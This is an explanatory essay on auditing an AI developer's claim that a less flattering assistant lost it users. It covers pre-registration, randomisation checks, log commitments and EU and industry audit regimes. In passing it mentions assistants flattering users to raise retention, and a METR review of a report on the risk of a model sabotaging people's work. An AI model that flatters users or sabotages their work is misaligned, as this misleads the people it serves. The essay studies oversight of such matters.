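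This is a good argument against league tables of retention, but a weaker one against publishing the result of a single past decision, because staff can't improve that result afterwards. Reporting how often each version took the user's side would also help, because readers could see when a developer had raised its retention by flattering people more.

If a developer gets more praise for sacrificing 4 points than 1, it also has a reason to look for a larger loss to report. It could use an artificially clingy assistant as the baseline, or search its results for the users who reacted worst and report only those. The sample disclosure makes this harder by naming the baseline and listing the other tests, but readers still have to trust that the list is complete.

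### Registering a test in advance

Drug trials have had the same problem. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the US Food and Drug Administration's records of 74 antidepressant trials with what journals had published about them. The agency considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, only three were published as not positive, 22 were never published, and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when about half had. Turner and colleagues could discover this because the trials had been registered with the agency before anyone knew the results.

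A developer could make such a list for personality changes. Before a test, Parley's makers would write down the two versions, the metric, the number of users, the length of the test and the subgroups they planned to report. They would give this plan to an independent registry, which would record the date. They would publish the result, whatever it was, within a fixed time after the test ended.

Parley's makers could keep the plan secret while the test ran. A common method is to publish a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Nobody can work out the plan from its hash, but changing even one word of the plan would produce a different hash. When the makers later published the plan, anyone could calculate its hash and confirm that the plan hadn't changed. The registry would also have to publish how many plans each developer had registered. Otherwise a developer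 could register ten plans and reveal only the one that suited it.

The number of plans changes how a reader should interpret a result. Suppose Parley's makers report a loss of 1.2 points with a standard error of 0.5, which makes the loss 2.4 times its standard error. If the change had no real effect, chance would produce a loss that large less than 1% of the time, so a single test would be fairly convincing. If the makers had run ten such tests and reported the worst, chance would produce at least one loss that large about 8% of the time. The reported result would look the same in both cases, so the reader needs the registry to know which calculation applies.

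Registration would also let readers infer more when a developer publishes nothing, because the unravelling argument works only if the audience knows that the evidence exists. If a registry showed that Parley's makers had finished a test of a less flattering version in March and had published nothing by December, readers could reasonably suspect that the result didn't support their claim.

There is some evidence that registration changes what researchers report. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 found a significant benefit in their main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 published afterwards. Other things changed over those decades, including the treatments that new drugs were compared with, so registration may not explain the whole fall. But researchers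 who name their main outcome in advance can't easily replace it with one that makes the results look better.

A developer could register only its tests of changes to the default assistant's personality, and agree not to claim that it sacrificed users or usage based on any other test. That might mean a few dozen plans a year. Registering all of its thousands of experiments wouldn't be sensible, because most concern matters such as the colour of a button.

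A developer could still cheat by running a small unregistered pilot, seeing which version lost users, and then registering a larger test that it expected to show a loss. The larger test would itself be sound, but the developer would have chosen it because of the pilot. Each plan should therefore list every earlier test of the same versions, as the specimen does with its two-week pilot. Outsiders could not tell whether a developer had left one out, but an employee could, as could anyone allowed to search the company's log of experiments.

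## How an outside audit of retention effects would work

An auditor who could search that log could also check whether the developer ran its tests properly. A developer that registers a sound plan can still assign users unevenly, lose part of the data or leave people out of the final count. Outsiders need private records to catch these faults, and some can't be detected after a test ends.

### From the plan to the published range

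Suppose Parley's makers are about to test version B, which flatters less, against version A, and they hire an auditor to check any loss they report. The makers and the auditor first register the test plan, including the measure of retention. The auditor also needs the power to change that measure. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits for the most advanced AI developers and argue that auditors should be able to define their own measures instead of approving the ones a company has picked.

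The auditor should then make the random assignment, or at least watch it being made. Parley's makers list the eligible users and give the auditor a hash of the list, so they can't change it unnoticed. The auditor supplies a random number only after receiving the hash. A program combines that number with each user's ID to decide which version the person gets. The makers can't steer devoted users towards candidate A, because they fixed the list before they knew the number. The auditor can later rerun the program to confirm every assignment.

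While the test runs, the auditor checks the logging, for example by creating 400 ordinary-looking accounts, 200 on each version, and opening Parley ten times from each on known days. The log should then contain 2,000 openings for each version. If it contains 1,996 for version A but only 1,900 for version B, the software is losing 5% of version B's openings. That would matter most for people who opened Parley only once in the last 28 days, since losing that one record would make them look as if they had left. Parley's makers shouldn't know which accounts are the auditor's.

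The auditor also has to compare everything else the two groups received. Version B might answer more slowly, or its users might get fewer notifications. Either difference could drive people away and make the loss from reduced flattery look larger than it is.

Finally, the auditor recomputes the effect from user-level records. These need only one row per person, with a code instead of a name, the assigned version and the dates that person opened Parley. The auditor should start from the original, unfiltered list of accounts, because a company's analysts often remove some before calculating the effect. For example, a bot filter that deletes accounts with a single visit would also delete real people who tried the new version once and quit.

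Parley's makers would then keep a holdout group on candidate A for several more months, so the auditor could see whether the loss grows or fades. Each month, the auditor would have to check who is still in the group and which version they are getting.

The usage data can't show whether the developer seriously considered launching candidate A or created it only as a baseline, so the auditor also reads the records of the launch decision. Useful records would include the results for every rejected candidate, the reasons for rejecting each one, and any forecast of lost users that staff made beforehand. Interviewing the staff involved would also help, since the records may leave out the real reason.

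Finally, the auditor publishes a range. Suppose the recomputed loss is 1.0 percentage point, with an interval of 0.4 to 1.6 to allow for chance, and the logging check shows that errors in the records could shift the result by another 0.2 points either way. The auditor could then report a loss of between 0.2 and 1.8 points. The report should also list what the auditor asked to see and didn't get. For example, the auditor might write, "We saw the records for all 80,000 people but not the results for two of the five rejected candidates."

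### Checking the split

An auditor can check the assignment with very little data. Suppose a test should have split 1,000,000 users evenly, but 501,500 of them are on candidate A and 498,500 on version B. If each person had an independent 50% chance of getting candidate A, the standard deviation of the number on candidate A would be

√(1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 500

One group has 1,500 more users than the expected 500,000, a difference of 3 standard deviations. Random assignment would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, in about one test in 370. The developer should explain how it assigned users to groups before anyone trusts the result.

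Even a gap of 0.15% of users can badly distort the result. Suppose the program assigned 501,500 people to each version, but 3,000 of those on version B quit before the log recorded them. If 70% of everyone assigned to version B stayed, that is 351,050 people. An auditor who divides that number by the 498,500 people in the log gets 70.4%. If 71% stayed on version A, the measured loss would be 0.6 percentage points instead of the true 1.0.

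Engineers call this fault a sample ratio mismatch. Microsoft reports finding it in about 6% of its A/B tests, and says that about 10% of one kind of test at LinkedIn used to have it. Microsoft's rate would mean 600 mismatches in 10,000 tests, but chance alone would produce a gap of at least 3 standard deviations in only about 27, so most mismatches probably come from real faults. lukasvermeer.nl's *Taxonomy Of Causes* lists faulty randomisation and putting users in the wrong group among the possible causes.

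The main paper on the subject is Fabijan and colleagues' *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments* (2019). Analytics Toolkit's *Does Your A/B Test Pass the Sample Ratio Mismatch Check?* quotes them as writing that a mismatch "in most cases completely invalidates experiment results". An auditor may be able to rescue a test by finding the cause, but removing 3,000 people from the other group to match the 3,000 who are missing wouldn't work, because nobody knows which ones to remove.

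A developer could split users evenly without assigning them at random, for example by putting 500,000 devoted users on candidate A and 500,000 casual ones on version B. To check for this, the auditor should compare what the two groups did before the test. If 40% of candidate A's users and 39% of version B's had opened Parley on at least ten days in the month before the test, the gap would be about ten times its standard error, far too large to be due to chance.

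Large companies can run such checks automatically. *Running HighQuality Experiments at Scale* (2022) describes a platform that has done so since early 2019, using one test to detect faulty randomisation and another to detect a mismatch as users arrive. An auditor could ask for the alerts from such a system, including those that staff dismissed.

### When the test is already over

Most claims of lost engagement are about changes that developers have already made. An auditor who arrives after the change can do only part of this work.

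| Step | During a new test | After a finished test |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the claim and metric | Agree on them before any data exist | Lost, unless the developer registered a plan or left a dated one in its files |
| Draw or witness the assignment | Supply the random number | Lost, though the auditor can still check the split and the groups' earlier behaviour |
| Check the logging | Use test accounts | Mostly lost, though payment records can confirm some activity |
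| Recompute the effect | Count everyone assigned | Possible if the user-level records survive |
| Keep a holdout | Extend it for months | Lost, unless the developer kept one |
| Read the launch decision | Collect the records as staff write them | Possible, but staff may have forgotten or left |
| Publish a range | Report chance and logging errors | Possible, with a wider range |

The comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o falls in the right-hand column. An auditor could recompute the difference in retention if OpenAI still has the records, and could read documents showing what executives knew when they chose the new model. Rerunning the test wouldn't recover the missing steps, because OpenAI would have to bring back the old model, and today's users have had more than a year to get used to its successors or leave.

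Payment records are useful in a late audit because another company often holds them. If Apple's records show 9,000 subscriptions among the people assigned to version B and Parley's log shows 8,200, the log is missing some of them. Free users have no payment records, so this check doesn't cover them.

### Facebook's video figures and the advertisers' response

Advertisers had to rely on technology companies' private usage figures before AI's critics did. In September 2016, Facebook admitted that it had overstated the average time people spent watching videos. According to Fortune (2016), it had left views shorter than three seconds out of the average for two years.

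Suppose 100 people start a video. 45 leave after one second and 55 watch for ten. The true average is about 6 seconds, but leaving out the 45 raises it to 10, which is 68% too high. ChannelNews' *Facebook Bungles Video Metric* reports that Facebook told the advertising agency Publicis Media it had probably overstated its own average by 60% to 80%. Time per active user is misleading in a similar way after a personality change, because it also leaves out people who left. An auditor who checked only Facebook's arithmetic might have missed the error, which was in the choice of whom to count.

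Advertisers then sued Facebook. Meyer (2018) reports in *Facebook Admitted That It Was Inflating Video Metrics* that they claimed Facebook had known of the problem since January 2015 and had inflated the figures by 150% to 900%. The advertisers' lawyers had seen about 80,000 pages of internal records. Facebook called the suit "without merit" but agreed to pay $40 million to settle it, according to Fortune (2019). The settlement left the size of the error in dispute.

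The advertisers also wanted regular checks. In *ANA CEO Bob Liodice on the Facebook Video Viewing Controversy*, Liodice asked for an audit and accreditation by the Media Rating Council (MRC), an industry body that accredits audience measurements. He headed an American advertisers' association whose members were spending more than $6 billion on media, part of it with Facebook. Facebook agreed to an MRC audit in February 2017. Fortune (2017) reported that Facebook would hand over data including how long each advertisement appeared on screen, in milliseconds.

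Axios' *Facebook receives accreditation in long-awaited metrics audit* (2018) reported that the first accreditation, in April 2018, covered only the number of advertisements served in Facebook's and Instagram's feeds. The dispute had started over a different figure, average viewing time, which Facebook had got wrong. AdExchanger explained that the audit would cover video in a later phase, using a standard that counts an advertisement as viewable if at least half of it is on screen for two seconds in a row. In a letter to Meta, the Media Rating Council (2025) renewed its accreditation of a count of two-second video plays. An advertiser can rely on that count more than on an unaudited one, but it doesn't measure average viewing time.

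When the MRC later accredited the measurement firm DoubleVerify to count advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, the audit went further and included parts of Facebook's own data collection and transmission, according to MediaPost's *MRC Accredits DoubleVerify To Measure Facebook, Instagram Impressions*. An audit of retention would need the same kind of access, because even a correct calculation can give a wrong result if the logs are faulty.

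### Whether advertising in ChatGPT has brought similar checks

OpenAI began selling advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, so it now has customers with a financial reason to doubt its figures. ChatGPT reported about 100 clicks to one agency whose own tracking showed 20, according to Digiday's *OpenAI’s measurement gaps are keeping ChatGPT ads budgets at test level*. Other agencies saw no such gap, so the cause may have been a problem with one campaign or with that agency's tracking.

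In Digiday's *OpenAI ads boss David Dugan on third-party measurement*, OpenAI's head of advertising called outside measurement "a natural step". It had begun on a small scale by October 2026. *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot* (Rijo, 2026) describes a trial in which Integral Ad Science, a firm that checks where ads appear, tells selected advertisers whether ChatGPT is a suitable setting for their ads. The firm hasn't disclosed how many advertisers are taking part or how it gets its data. Digiday's *OpenAI moves to make ChatGPT ads more measurable* reports that this trial and a similar one with DoubleVerify take place in controlled test environments, without access to real conversations.

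These trials are about the content around an advertisement, so they can't show whether people came back after a personality change. Advertisers would probably care about retention only if it changed how many people saw their advertisements. If they pressed for accredited counts of advertisements, though, an auditor would have to test whether ChatGPT's log records each visit correctly, and a retention audit could rely on some of that work.

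### What the EU's Digital Services Act adds

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing risks to users' mental well-being. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to receive the designation, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

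The Act requires companies to publish their user counts every six months. OpenAI declared an average of about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, and the designation rests on such declarations (PPC Land, 2026). According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), OpenAI's figure covers only ChatGPT's search feature, which a fraction of the assistant's users use. The count is also only a total, so it can't show how many users OpenAI lost by making its model less flattering.

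The annual audit looks more promising, because the company must give its auditor access to all relevant data and premises. But the auditor judges whether the company has met its legal duties, and the Act doesn't require it to report how many users it lost because of a design choice. An auditor checking whether OpenAI had taken dependence on ChatGPT seriously might well read an A/B test of a less flattering model. The auditor could then publish an opinion that OpenAI had assessed the risk properly, with no mention of what the test showed about retention.

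The first audit reports under the Act appeared in late November 2024, about 15 months after the first group of platforms came under the strictest rules. On the same timetable, the first audit of ChatGPT would appear in spring 2028. Critics of the first audits objected that the platforms had chosen and paid their auditors, mostly large accounting firms. The Act does forbid fees that depend on the result and limits how long one firm can audit the same company. There were also few agreed standards, so auditors often judged a platform against the platform's own interpretation of its duties. Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which were the ones many readers cared about most.

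Researchers may get closer to the figures, because the Act lets vetted researchers request private data to study risks to people in the EU. They apply through the regulator in the country where the company is established, which for OpenAI is Ireland. They could reasonably ask how often people returned under each model if they were studying whether flattery makes lonely people dependent on ChatGPT, but not if they were studying whether OpenAI deserved credit for sacrificing usage. OpenAI could also ask the regulator to narrow a request that threatened its trade secrets.

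The Commission has the strongest powers. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission can examine the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems. It can demand internal test results and fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover for supplying misleading information, and up to 6% for breaking the Act's main rules. But it will use those powers to look for harm, and it may keep what it learns confidential. How far the powers extend to conversations without a search will probably become clear only as the Commission uses them.

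### AI audit proposals and retention data

Audits designed for AI developers mostly cover topics other than user retention. The proposal by Brundage and colleagues is among the broadest, since it would have auditors examine whole companies and not just their models. One of the four kinds of risk it covers, "emergent social phenomena", includes addiction to AI and emotional dependence on it. An auditor studying that risk would have good reason to check whether flattery brings people back.

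The proposal sets out four levels of assurance, from a check of one system over a few weeks to continuous verification meant to detect deliberate deception. At the first level, the auditor can test several versions of a model and see some internal information about it. At the second, the audit takes months, and the auditor also interviews product staff and sees records of how the company made its decisions. The interviews and records would help establish why a developer rejected a more popular candidate. The lists of what auditors should see at these two levels don't mention retention or A/B test results, though an auditor might find some of this information in the decision records.

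Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They warn that audits at these levels may catch mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. This is a serious limit when a developer claims to have sacrificed users or usage, because readers mainly worry that the developer has misled them. At the third level, the auditor could examine any area of concern, including retention, but Brundage and colleagues don't think that level is feasible yet.

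One of the first audits they place at the lowest level was by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, which reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of a model sabotaging people's work. Auditors with limited time will usually, and understandably, examine dangers like that rather than whether a friendlier model would have kept more users.

Laws on advanced AI have a similar emphasis. Brundage and colleagues compared their four kinds of risk with existing rules and found that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave out emergent social phenomena. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes them in part. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and a company could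 appoint the auditor without showing it any A/B tests.

A developer could add retention to an audit it has already agreed to. If the auditor is already reading launch decisions and interviewing product staff, checking one A/B test would take only modest extra work.

### Confirming a result without taking the data

An auditor doesn't need a copy of everyone's usage data, and privacy is a good reason not to provide one. In a secure computing environment, the data stay on machines the auditor can't copy from. The auditor writes a program that counts how many people assigned to each version came back, and Parley's makers read it to make sure it does nothing else. The program then runs on the records and outputs only the totals.

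The developer could still cheat by running a different program and sending back a false total. A hardware enclave, a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't normally read, makes this harder. The processor signs a statement identifying the program it ran, and the auditor can check that this was the agreed program.

The environment can also add a little random noise to each total, so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is included. With 40,000 people on each version, randomly adding or subtracting ten from the number who stayed would change the retention rate by only 0.025 percentage points. In a group of 50, the same noise would change the rate by 20 points, which would make the result useless.

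A cryptographic commitment lets the auditor detect later edits to the logs. Each night during the test, Parley's makers publish a hash of that day's log. Months later, the auditor's program recalculates the hashes from the records it has received and compares them with the published ones. In a test with 40,000 people per version, a loss of 1.0 percentage point is only 400 people. The makers could fake such a loss by deleting those people's final visits from version B's log, but the auditor would notice if they did so after publishing the hashes.

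A zero-knowledge proof would also let the developer prove that it had done a calculation correctly on the committed data without showing anyone the data. Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built such a system in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024). A developer commits to its data and model, then answers an auditor's question with a result and a proof that it calculated the result correctly. They tried the system on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems. Comparing two retention rates takes far less calculation than training a model, so the mathematics shouldn't be the main obstacle.

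Around the 2020 US election, Meta let outside academics work with its staff on large experiments with consenting users of Facebook and Instagram. The academics registered their plans and had the final say over the main papers, while Meta's staff handled the raw data. In one experiment, people whose feeds showed the newest posts first spent much less time on the platforms than people with the usual ranking. A reader would want something much like this from an AI developer: a randomised comparison, a measure of lost use and authors from outside the company. But Michael Wagner, the academic who observed the project, called the arrangement "independence by permission", because Meta decided what was possible.

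None of these methods can show that the original log was complete. If Parley's software never recorded 5% of version B's visits, the hashes would still match and the enclave would still run the agreed program, but the result would be wrong.

Through a project called Social Science One, Facebook offered academics a dataset of the links people shared. It added random noise to the data to protect their privacy. An Italian researcher, Fabio Giglietto, noticed that the numbers didn't match a separate report by the company. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the data had left out about half of its American users, and blamed a technical error. The omission was unrelated to the privacy protections, and Giglietto found it only because he had a second source to compare.

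Even with the best cryptography, an auditor of an AI assistant would want test accounts, payment records or another source of data that the developer doesn't control.

### Signs that an audit has gone wrong

An auditor who depends on a client's money may not want to disappoint that client. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited, and they call for other ways of paying for audits. Readers should be wary if a report doesn't disclose the fee, or if the developer changed auditors shortly before a favourable result.

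A developer that wants credit for a sacrifice would like the auditor to confirm a large loss, whereas financial auditors worry that a client has exaggerated its success. An auditor used to catching inflated growth might pay too little attention to things that could inflate a loss, such as a slow version B or a weak effort to keep its users.

A developer could also offer the auditor a single, carefully chosen test. If the developer ran five tests and the other four showed no loss, even a sound audit of that one can be misleading. Brundage and colleagues describe a related error, "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. The auditor should ask for the full list of experiments and read some at random. Suppose a log contains 1,000 experiments whose titles don't mention personality, but 20 of them tested it. An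 auditor who read 100 of the 1,000 at random would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 20. Unless the audit report explains who chose the test and how many others there were, readers can't rule out that the developer picked a favorable one.

A holdout can give a wrong result without anyone noticing. If 20% of the people meant to stay on candidate A also use version B, perhaps through a second account, a true loss of 1.0 point will appear as about 0.8. An auditor can detect this if the log records which version wrote each answer. The old version can also change during the test. In 2024, after the papers from the 2020 election project had appeared, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues showed that Facebook had made emergency changes to its usual ranking during the experiment, which reduced the amount of untrustworthy news people saw. The control group had therefore not been using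 the ordinary Facebook that many readers had in mind. The same problem could affect an assistant's control group if the developer made candidate A less flattering halfway through the test, after a week of bad publicity.

A sound audit of the wrong measure is the easiest failure to miss. Facebook's first accreditation was genuine, but it covered the number of advertisements served, while advertisers had been misled about viewing time. Similarly, a developer could announce that an auditor "verified our approach to honesty" when the auditor tested only whether the assistant flattered less. If the report doesn't name a retention measure, a baseline and a number of users, the auditor hasn't confirmed that the developer lost users.
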